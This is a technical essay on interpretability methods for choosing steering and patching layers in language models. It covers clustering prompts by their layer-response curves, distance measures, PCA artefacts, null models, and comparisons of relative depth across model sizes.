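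Predicting a layer for each prompt takes little extra time once the sweep exists. Gadgil and colleagues needed 7 hours per behaviour for the sweep in Llama and 11 in Qwen, but they needed the same sweep to choose a fixed layer. The predictor trained in about a second and added less than half a second per question. The main drawback is that the gain may be small or may come from a bias in the vector, in which case a better vector would help more. They also tested a method that generates a separate steering vector for each question. At a fixed layer, it had a slope of 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen, higher than the shared vector achieved at predicted layers. Using predicted layers with this method raised the slope by 13% in Llama and 10% in Qwen.

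Steering several layers is riskier because each extra layer adds more steering. In *Where to Steer*, steering at the two best predicted layers instead of one raised the slope of the shared vector by 16% in Llama and 25% in Qwen, and adding a third layer lowered it slightly. With a separate vector for each question, adding a second layer roughly halved the slope. These comparisons don't show whether the behaviour spans several layers, since stronger steering at one layer might have had the same effect.

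Picking the highest layers from an averaged sweep and steering them all at full strength is especially risky. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered the layers with the highest average effects in 2,400 test runs, half at full strength and half with the strength at each layer divided by the square root of the number of steered layers. Steering one layer turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones, while steering five turned 249 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 228 wrong ones. Some combinations also made the models' written explanations repetitive or incoherent, almost always for one trait in Llama. Reducing the strength prevented most of this damage. With four layers steered, Llama lost an average of 4 percentage points at full strength and gained 10 at the reduced strength.

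The layers with the highest average effects in a sweep don't necessarily work best together. In 14 of 24 cases, the top three layers by average effect differed from the best set of three. A fair test would tune the steering strength separately for each option, then use new prompts to compare one layer for all prompts, one layer per group, one layer per prompt, and several layers together.

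## Group prompts by the shape of their curves

Nelwan and Wicaksono could split their steering prompts by target answer, Yes or No, because they already suspected that it mattered. An experimenter without such a suspicion can first group the curves by shape, then look for what the prompts in each group have in common. A plateau might come from two or three kinds of prompt, each peaking at its own depth. But clustering algorithms return groups even when the data contain none.

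### Which curves to keep and how to scale them

Some curves are too noisy to place in any group. The experimenter can identify them with a limit on the standard error, fixed before anyone looks at the shapes. Splitting a prompt's donors into halves and correlating the two resulting curves across layers would leave only prompts with peaks, because a flat curve has no ups and downs to correlate. Every broad curve would be excluded, however precisely it had been measured. Prompts that reliably respond at no layer form a separate group, which the experimenter should count and set aside.

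The next decision is whether to normalise the heights. The Gaussian peaks in the earlier 32-layer example have a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 layers. The Euclidean distance between such a peak and one of height 0.3 at the same layer is 1.14, compared with 1.38 for an equally tall peak two layers deeper. Clustering the raw curves may therefore sort the prompts by strength rather than depth. That may suit an engineer choosing steering layers, but for a question about depth it is better to divide each curve by its area. The division magnifies the noise in weak curves. If two curves have a standard error of 0.05, and one peaks at 0.1 and the other at 1, the weaker curve ends up ten times as noisy, so very weak curves belong with the prompts that don't respond.

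### Peaks at layers 8, 10 and 20

The clusters also depend on how the experimenter measures the distance between two curves. Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences at each layer and takes the square root. Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two curves across layers. Earth mover's distance treats each curve as a heap of earth with a total of 1, and measures the least work that would turn one heap into the other, counting the amount of earth times the number of layers it moves. For curves over layers this is simple to calculate:

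EMD = Σ_ℓ | S_i(ℓ) − S_j(ℓ) |

where S_i(ℓ) is the share of curve i's area that lies at or before layer ℓ. The table applies these distances, and a time-warping distance, to three of the Gaussian peaks.

| | Layers 8 and 10 | Layers 10 and 20 | Layers 8 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Correlation distance | 0.43 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Earth mover's distance | 2 | 10 | 12 |
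| Time-warping distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Euclidean distance is almost the same for curves that peak 10 layers apart as for curves that peak 12 layers apart. For two equal Gaussian peaks with standard deviation σ, d layers apart, the squared distance is proportional to 1 − exp(−d²/4σ²), which levels off once the peaks stop overlapping. With σ = 1.5 layers, the distance reaches 91% of its maximum at four layers and 99% at six. Correlation distance has the same problem because it is equivalent to Euclidean distance on standardised curves.

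Earth mover's distance keeps growing as the gap between peaks widens, and it separates curves that have the same centre of mass. A curve with equal peaks at layers 8 and 24 is 8 away from a curve with one peak at layer 16, because each half of the mass has to move eight layers. However, the measure requires curves without negative values, and a constant background makes peaks look closer together. Adding 0.05 at every layer shrinks the distance between the peaks at layers 8 and 20 from 12 to 8.4, so the experimenter should subtract a baseline first.

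Time-warping distances, which are common for speech and other signals that vary in speed, stretch and compress the horizontal axis until two curves match as closely as possible. Three identical peaks at different layers then have a distance of zero, which hides their differences in depth. Limiting the warp to three layers doesn't solve the problem, because the peaks at 8 and 10 would still count as identical, and the one at 20 would be equally far from both. Warping is useful for other questions, such as whether some prompts have two peaks and others only one.

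### Groups cut from a continuum

K-means sorts data into k groups to minimise the squared distances from each group's mean. Suppose that the peaks are spread evenly over layers 8 to 24, with no real groups. The curves differ only in where they peak, so the experimenter can simply cluster the peak layers. K-means with three groups cuts the range at about layers 13 and 19. The groups' mean curves are neat hills about 0.65 high, centred near layers 11, 16 and 21, and the experimenter could easily mistake them for early, middle and late mechanisms.

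The usual measures of fit don't reveal the mistake. If peak depths are evenly spread, dividing them into k groups leaves 1/k² of the variance unexplained, so two groups explain 75% and three explain 89%. The silhouette score compares each prompt's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, and a score of 1 means perfect separation. Cutting an even spread in half gives an average score of 0.63. Two real groups centred on layers 8 and 20, each with a standard deviation of one layer, would score about 0.91.

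### Arches and waves from a single shift

Researchers often reduce curves to a few dimensions before clustering them, typically with principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. A small shift c changes a curve f as follows:

f(ℓ − c) ≈ f(ℓ) − c · f′(ℓ) + ½c² · f″(ℓ)

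The first component therefore resembles the slope of the peak, and each prompt's score on it is proportional to c. The second resembles the curvature, and its scores depend on c². Plotting one score against the other gives a parabola, although the prompts differ in only one respect. K-means could easily split this arch into a left arm, a top and a right arm.

*Raman signatures of ferroic domain walls captured by principal component analysis* (2018) demonstrates the first part of this with simulated spectra of light scattered from crystals. When some of the spectra had a slightly shifted peak, the first component looked like the peak's derivative. This effect was clear when the peak was 1000 times as high as the noise, but PCA could no longer detect the shift when the ratio was 10. A PCA plot without an arch is therefore weak evidence that the peaks don't shift.

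If the peaks are spread over a range much wider than one peak, the covariance between two layers depends mainly on how far apart they are, and the principal components are roughly waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) summarises a 2023 paper by Shinn on these "phantom oscillations", which can come from noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, warns that the patterns PCA finds need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data. *Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives an example of 100 curves, each built by adding up six shifted copies of one shape. It shows six ordinary components for these curves, whereas a method that allows for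 shifts describes them with one component and its shifted copies. Similarly, finding six components in a layer sweep doesn't imply that there are six processes.

Ecologists call the arch the horseshoe effect, and Holmes, Diaconis and Goel (2008) study it in a related family of methods (*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*). According to *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data*, the arch can appear when the mix of microbes changes along a single gradient such as soil acidity. The review attributes the bend to distance measures that stop increasing once two samples have no microbes in common. Euclidean distance fails in the same way for peaks that don't overlap. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017) object to calling the horseshoe an artefact, because it can help analysts discover where different microbes live (*Uncovering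 the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*).

The two positions are compatible because the order of the points along an arch can reflect a real gradient even if the second axis doesn't represent a second factor. For a layer sweep, colouring each point by its peak layer shows whether the arch just orders the prompts by peak depth. A gap along the arch would then suggest groups, but the bend would not.

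### Two nulls and a fresh set of prompts

The earlier section on measuring single prompts describes a simulation in which all prompts share one curve apart from height and noise. This simulation also works as a one-cluster null. The experimenter clusters the simulated curves in the same way as the real ones and compares the scores. A better score for the real curves shows that they differ in shape, but not that they form separate groups, because curves whose depths vary continuously would also score better than the null.

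The gap statistic, a standard way to choose the number of groups, has a similar limitation. It compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be if the points were scattered evenly through a box around the data. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used it when grouping prompts by the connections that mattered inside a model. On datasets with two or three kinds of prompt, it chose a median of ten groups. One likely reason is that real data fill very little of a 20-dimensional box. For instance, shifted copies of one curve lie along a single bent line, and any short piece of that line is tight compared with points scattered through the box.

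A continuous-shift null deals with this alternative directly:

s*_i(ℓ) = a_i · f(ℓ − c_i) + e*_i(ℓ)

As before, a_i is the prompt's height and e* is its resampled noise. The shared shape, f, is estimated from the held-out aligned average. The experimenter draws the peak layers c_i from a smooth distribution with no gaps and the same between-prompt variance as the real data. If the real silhouette score is no higher than the simulated ones, the data don't support groups over a continuum. Relating peak depth to features such as prompt length would then be more informative than dividing the prompts into types.

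The groups need to be tested on new prompts, but passing the test doesn't show that they are distinct. An experimenter can assign each new prompt to the nearest group and check whether it responds best at that group's layers. Groups that came from noise will fail, but groups cut from a continuum will pass. If peaks are spread evenly over layers 8 to 24, k-means will split them near layer 16 in every large sample, and prompts on either side of the split will peak at different depths.

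A better check is to compare the clusters with labels that weren't used to form them, such as the template, the topic, the expected answer or the subject's position in the sentence. For the mathematics and physics rules that peaked at different depths in different forms, a good clustering should separate worked instances from formulas without being told which is which. Shuffling the labels many times shows how much agreement arises by chance. Using the labels to choose the distance measure or the number of groups would invalidate the test.

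### Clusters of individual prompts

In 2026 several teams compared individual prompts by their circuits instead of their layer curves. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. Circuits don't show which layer is best for an intervention, but the studies show how well grouping works when researchers know something about the prompts.

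Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each "John and Mary" sentence that a model completed correctly. Their 3,000 sentences covered two orders of the names and 15 wordings. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined elements found in only one of them, then clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed smaller clusters that followed the wording.

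The clustering didn't use the template labels, so their agreement with the clusters is good evidence that the circuits vary systematically. It is weaker evidence that the circuits fall into separate types. Each sentence has one of two name orders, with nothing in between, so the gap between the clusters may come from the design of the dataset. The distance also saturates at 1, the value for any two circuits with nothing in common.

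Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits of two template groups in GPT-2 small. They also tested whether a model with fewer non-zero weights would merge the circuits for different templates. The overlap between these circuits rose, but so did the overlap between circuits for entirely different tasks, and they found no strong evidence that the model had merged the templates' circuits. In one case, they tried to use a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

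Rai and colleagues studied what happens when researchers find a single circuit by averaging over different kinds of prompts, much as a layer sweep averages curves. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
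|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the addition and boxes circuits, although it looks like one mechanism that serves both tasks. It shared 15% of its connections only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the boxes circuit. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism.

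They then used k-means to cluster single prompts by how much each connection contributed to the answer. When the dataset mixed several tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The results within a single task were less clear. They compared 136 pairs of prompt variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. Clustering separated the variants in all seven of these, but in the remaining pairs the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of the same sizes. One of the seven pairs barely qualified, with a shortfall of 5.9 points in one direction against a noise threshold of 5.3. The researchers also had to give the algorithm the number of variants.

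One of their experiments gave a result that closely resembles a continuum of peak depths. The prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60 to 76% of their connections, but those for the first and last positions shared only 41%, with a steady decline in between. K-means isolated the first and last positions almost perfectly and scattered the six middle positions over the other clusters. The circuits for the first and last positions also differ in function. On questions about the last box, the last position's circuit scored 0.93 and the first position's scored 0.27. But the seventh position's circuit scored 0.82, so the positions seem to form mostly a gradient, which eight clusters would describe poorly.

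### When different circuits do the same work

Even clusters that match a label may not correspond to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a task in which the model is given a sequence of words, then the start of it again, and has to copy the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits showed only a tiny sign of specialisation by word frequency. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% between circuits for words in the same frequency band and 36.6% between circuits for words in different bands.

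They then added the connections found in only one band's circuit to the connections common to all bands. If the added connections were specialised, they would help mainly with their own band. Across the five models, they improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own.

A negative result like this is informative only if the method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. To test this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, removing attention heads damaged copying but not use of the table, and removing MLPs did the opposite, which confirmed that the routes were separate. The same analysis found that the circuits for the two routes overlapped by 21%, compared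 with 79% for repeated extractions of one route. Connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

The control makes the main result more convincing, although a four-layer model trained to have two routes is an easy case. The paper also raises the standard of evidence for the studies of templates, because a difference in structure is not enough. Rai and colleagues did run a functional test, but only seven of their 136 pairs failed in both directions. The paper doesn't refute the studies of templates, though, because changing the order of the names may require different processing, whereas using rarer words does not.

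Another of the paper's results matters more for layer sweeps. The researchers converted the state at each layer directly into word probabilities and noted where these settled on the model's final prediction. They settled 61 to 72% of the way through the network for common words and 78 to 90% for rare words. The difference was about seven layers in the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B. If peak layers in a sweep shifted in the same way, clustering would separate common from rare words by depth even though the same circuits work for both.

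Swapping states between two groups of prompts can test whether they use the same mechanism, but the choice of layer matters. When the researchers replaced the final token's state with one from another frequency band, the output followed the new state's answer at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest. They did this at late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the state may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it. An experimenter comparing an early-peaking group with a late-peaking one should therefore also swap states at earlier layers, before the answer has formed.

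## Compare models with different numbers of layers

Averaging sweeps over several models can blend peaks at different layers into a plateau, just as averaging over prompts can. It also requires a common horizontal axis, because layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but in the first half of a 48-layer one. Researchers often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. This assumes that each stage of computation occurs at the same relative depth in shallow and deep models, and the evidence for that is mixed.

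### Putting curves on one grid

Relative depth is x = n/L, where n is the layer number, counted from 1, and L is the number of layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead counts layers from 0 and divides by L − 1, so the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. The two definitions differ by up to 1/L, which is 0.08 in a 12-layer model and 0.02 in a 48-layer one. Comparing a shallow model from one paper with a deep model from another could therefore show a small shift caused only by the different definitions.

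The layers of different models fall at different points on this axis, so the curves need a common grid. Linear interpolation estimates the value at x from the layers on either side:

s(x) = (1 − w) · s(n) + w · s(n + 1)

Here n is the integer part of xL and w is the fractional part. At x = 0.4 in a 12-layer model, xL is 4.8, so the estimate is 20% of the value at layer 4 plus 80% of the value at layer 5.

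Resampling models onto a shared depth grid can hide or widen a peak. A 12-point grid samples a 48-layer model only at layers 4, 8, 12 and so on, so it misses a peak at layers 5 to 7. Averaging the four layers in each bin keeps that peak but lowers it to three-quarters of its height. A 48-point grid keeps every layer of the 48-layer model, but interpolation turns a single-layer peak in a 12-layer model into a triangle seven grid points wide. For flip rates, it is best to calculate the area under the curve before interpolating. On a relative-depth axis, this area is the average share of layers at which a prompt flips, and multiplying it by the model's number of layers gives the average number of layers at which it flips.

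### Stages that stretch and stages that don't

If stages stretch in proportion to the number of layers, a stage at layers 3 and 4 of a 12-layer model takes up layers 9 to 16 of a 48-layer model. But a stage may instead take up the same few layers in every model. The table compares a fixed stage with a stretching one in the four sizes of GPT-2.

| | 12 layers | 24 layers | 36 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
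| Relative depth of layer 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Share of the model covered by a 3-layer peak | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Layers in a stage that always covers 25% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Suppose all four models have a peak of height 1 at layers 5 to 7. If we average by relative depth, the peaks spread out between 0.08 and 0.58. The average is 0.25 over most of that range and 0.5 where two models overlap, with one short gap. This scatter comes entirely from the choice of axis, since averaging by layer number gives a single peak of height 1. If the stage were always halfway through the model, averaging by layer number would instead scatter the peaks over layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, and averaging by relative depth would line them up.

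Plotting both versions is a simple check. The earlier comparison of maxima also works here, with models in place of prompts. If an axis aligns the models, the maximum of the averaged curve is close to the average of the individual models' maxima.

In the second row of the table, the same 3-layer peak covers 25% of the smallest model and 6% of the largest, so a researcher who measures width only in relative depth could conclude that larger models localise the computation more. If the stage instead stretches with model depth, a researcher who counts only layers could conclude that larger models distribute the computation more. Patching windows cause the same confusion, since a five-layer window covers 42% of a 12-layer model and 10% of a 48-layer one.

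Many stages may lie between these extremes. A simple model for the position of a stage is

n = c + rL, so x = r + c/L

If c is 0, the stage's position scales in proportion to the model's depth, and if r is 0, it stays at a fixed layer. A stage that always comes a fixed number of layers before the end has r = 1 and a negative c. A line can be fitted perfectly to any two models with different depths, so testing it takes at least three depths, preferably from one model family.

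### Report each model before pooling

Before pooling results across models, the experimenter should measure the width of each prompt's curve and the scatter of the peaks within each model, and report both in layers and in relative depth. The ratio of the mean curve's maximum to the average of the individual curves' maxima can be compared between models of different depth, because switching from layers to relative depth rescales scatter and width by the same factor.

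Noise makes that comparison less fair because it inflates the highest of 48 readings more than the highest of 12. For a flat curve, the inflation is 2.23 standard errors with 48 readings and 1.63 with 12. Held-out peak heights avoid this bias.

Noise can also produce a pattern that looks like proportional stretching. When curves are flat, their measured peaks have a standard deviation of 3.5 layers in a 12-layer model and 13.9 layers in a 48-layer model, or 0.29 of the depth in both. A constant scatter in relative depth is therefore evidence of stretching only after the experimenter has removed the variance within prompts.

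### Evidence that layers correspond in proportion

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B with the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. They found that the predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than a model that adds new kinds of computation.

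*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 models from five developers. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar internal states. Two layers count as similar if texts have the same neighbours in both. The most similar layers of two models generally lay at proportional depths.

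Their statistical test doesn't distinguish matching by relative depth from matching by layer number. For every pair of models, similarity was higher inside a diagonal band of layer pairs than outside it. But when one model has 80 layers and the other 32, the band pairs layer 10 of the smaller model with every layer from 10 to 58 of the larger one. That range includes both the one-to-one match (layer 10) and the proportional match (layer 25), so a significant result doesn't favour either. Their opening example isn't very proportional either. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) shared seven of ten neighbours for one text, but their relative depths are 0.31 and 0.48.

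Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, provide evidence over a wider range of depths. They propose four stages of inference:

1. The model combines word pieces into words and names.
2. It builds up features of the text.
3. It turns those features into candidate next tokens.
4. It sharpens the final prediction.

To locate the third stage, Lad and colleagues counted "prediction neurons", whose output raises the probability of particular tokens. In 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, these neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through. The midpoint is layer 6 in the smallest GPT-2 and layer 24 in the largest, so the neurons do not appear at the same layer number in every model. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averaging over many tokens may hide what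 happens to particular kinds of token.

All three studies describe general properties of layers. Matching internal states don't guarantee that a particular intervention works best at the same relative depth. The best layer for detecting a particular property can also shift widely between model sizes. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The best layer was at a relative depth of 0.96 in the 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 and 0.02 in the 14B version, the two sizes that Csordás and colleagues found to be stretched copies of each other. In Gemma 2 it moved from 0.98 in the 9B model to 0.30 in the 27B model.

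Both results can be right. If a classifier works almost equally well at many layers, a tiny difference in accuracy can move the best layer from one end of the model to the other. A classifier also shows only where information is readable, which may be well before the layers where steering works.

### Early layers that don't stretch

The assumption looks weakest at the start of the model. Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B and found that the early layers matched almost one-to-one, while the middle layers of the larger model corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. They report that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match almost one-to-one. Layer 15 is at relative depth 0.47 in Mistral-7B and 0.19 in Llama-3.1-70B, so averaging by relative depth would put matching layers far apart.

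Liu and colleagues found a similar division in the Pythia models, although their fixed region was much smaller. The first and last layers turned the internal state by large angles that hardly changed with the depth of the model, while the middle layers made smaller updates in deeper models. Together with the results of Lad and colleagues, this suggests that the middle stretches more than the ends as models get deeper.

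The best causal evidence for a fixed stage comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which studied how models rebuild a word from its pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". Busigin and Pinter paired split words that the model rebuilt well with ones it rebuilt badly, then patched states from the good run into the bad one. In Llama-2-7B, patching the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) closed 53% of the gap between the runs, more than any other single component in that comparison.

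Across twelve models, rebuilding took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, the more recent way of representing word order, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Busigin and Pinter conclude that position encoding, rather than scale, determines how many layers rebuilding takes. It took up the first 6 to 30% of the layers, a range that partly reflects differences in model depth.

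In the same experiments, words split into three pieces needed about three more layers than words split into two, and each further piece added less than one layer. A set of prompts that mixes short and long words would therefore have peaks at different depths. If the delay were three layers in every model, it would be 25% of the depth of a 12-layer model but only 6% of a 48-layer one, so the scatter would seem to shrink in models with more layers when measured as a percentage of depth.

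### Whether harder prompts peak later

Harder prompts might need more steps and so peak at later layers. A mixture of easy and hard prompts would then have scattered peaks. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 models. They skipped one layer at a time, measured how much the computation at later tokens changed, and took the centre of mass of these effects across layers. The centre of mass did not move to later layers for harder mathematics problems, or for questions that required the model to combine more facts.

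This makes difficulty a less likely cause of scattered peaks, at least in these models. But the experiments used only 20 examples per level, and a centre of mass can stay still while individual peaks move in opposite directions. They also recorded the largest effect over tokens and prompts, so a layer that matters for one prompt counts as important for the whole group. The rules that peaked about 11 layers apart in GPT-J suggest that the form of a prompt can still matter when its difficulty doesn't.

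A constant depth is not inevitable either. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly did not produce this effect.

### Peaks that differ between model families

Matching layers by relative depth can't align models that do the same thing at different relative depths. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery. For each behaviour, Raj scanned all layers, then tested nine steering strengths at each of nine neighbouring layers and selected the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.

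| | Number of layers | Selected layers, counted from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Layer 13 was the selected layer in 15 of 21 cases across the three 32-layer models. Qwen2.5 has fewer layers, but its selected layers were later, so they don't match the other models' in either layer number or relative depth. The models differ in architecture and training as well as depth, and we can't tell from the table which of these differences matters. The layers were selected from averages over questions, so a narrow range across seven behaviours doesn't mean that individual questions peak at nearby layers.

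In another experiment, Raj steered one behaviour, measured the change in another, and averaged the size of the change over all four models at seven relative depths. The average peaked at 0.036 near a depth of 0.42 and was between 0.006 and 0.016 elsewhere. This average can't rule out an equally high peak at a different depth in one of the four models. For example, if three models had a peak of 0.048 at 0.42 and Qwen2.5 had a peak of 0.048 at 0.67, with no effect elsewhere, the average would be 0.036 at 0.42 and 0.012 at 0.67, which is within the range reported for the other depths.

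Causal traces of factual recall differ between families too. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced 100 factual prompts in three models, before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation). They restored the state at the subject's last token and averaged the recovery over the prompts where the corruption had a measurable effect. The last column below shows how many layers in the tuned model had at least half the peak layer's recovery.

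| | Number of layers | Peak before tuning | Peak after tuning | Layers at half the peak or more, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 32 | 11 (0.34) | 12 (0.38) | at least 10 (31%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 (0.13) | 4 (0.13) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8 (0.22) | 14 (0.39) | at least 10 (28%) |

OLMo2 and Llama-3.1 have the same number of layers but peak seven or eight layers apart. Qwen3 has the tallest curve but not the narrowest, although Kwon and colleagues describe it as having the "sharpest factual concentration". Measured by width at half height, Llama-3.1 is more localised than Qwen3. These widths come from averaged curves, so they could include scatter between prompts.

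The six-layer shift in Qwen3 also makes the change from tuning look larger than it was. Layer 14 already had the third-highest recovery before tuning (0.70, compared with 0.83 at layer 8), and layer 8 still had 0.81 afterwards. Only 48 prompts were usable before tuning and 41 after, and they may not have been the same ones. Kwon and colleagues kept any prompt whose corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 0.01. If corruption lowered that probability by only 0.02 and a patch then raised it by 0.4, that prompt would score 20 and add almost 0.5 to the average over 41 prompts. Comparing the medians, or only the prompts usable in both versions, would show whether the peak really moved.

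Other comparisons show differences of similar size. Across five models, the prompt-injection sweeps peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which studied how models represent programming concepts, found the clearest signal around layers 17 to 19 in a Qwen model and layers 6 to 7 in a DeepSeek model. Each model used nearly the same layers for Python and Rust, which suggests the location depends more on the model than on the programming language.

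### What model size can reveal about scattered peaks

A plateau averaged over models can't show that peaks are scattered across prompts. If all prompts peaked at the same layer within each of two models, but that layer differed between the models, the averaged curve would still be broad. If the curve seems to narrow as models get larger, the individual peaks might be narrower, the peaks for different prompts might be closer together, or a stage with a fixed number of layers might cover a smaller share of the model.

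Measuring scatter separately within each model is more informative. If the scatter between prompts stays at 3 layers as models get deeper, the prompts probably differ by a fixed number of steps, as words with different numbers of pieces do. If it grows from 3 layers to 12 as the model goes from 12 layers to 48, the difference between prompts grows in proportion to the model's depth.

Running the same prompts through several models also tests whether the scatter is real. The experimenter ranks the prompts by peak layer in each model and correlates the rankings. Measurement errors in different models should be largely independent, so a clear correlation suggests that some prompts really peak later than others. The experimenter doesn't have to choose between layer number and relative depth, because stretching or shifting all the peaks doesn't change their order. A low correlation is harder to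 interpret because the models may process the prompts differently. A positive correlation can be misleading if the same prompts are noisy in every model, since noise pulls their average measured peaks towards the middle. Using only prompts with small errors in both models reduces that risk.

Existing models with different numbers of layers also differ in width, training data and design. *DEPTHBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by training its own models. Its main set ranges from 16 to 70 layers, with nearly the same training recipe and a total size of about 400 million parameters. With the standard residual stream, going from 16 to 32 layers made the models slightly worse at predicting text, raising the loss from 2.759 to 2.782. The same change lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 in models with several parallel residual streams, and also lowered it when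 each layer could read all earlier layers' outputs directly. In these two designs, the layers also remained more different from one another than in the standard design.

Proportional stretching may therefore not hold in newer models with redesigned residual connections, since the evidence for it comes from models with a standard residual stream. Wang and colleagues have released their trained models, so a researcher could run layer sweeps on models of each depth and design, using the same simple prompts. The deeper models are narrower to keep their size constant, so comparing them would still not isolate the effect of depth.
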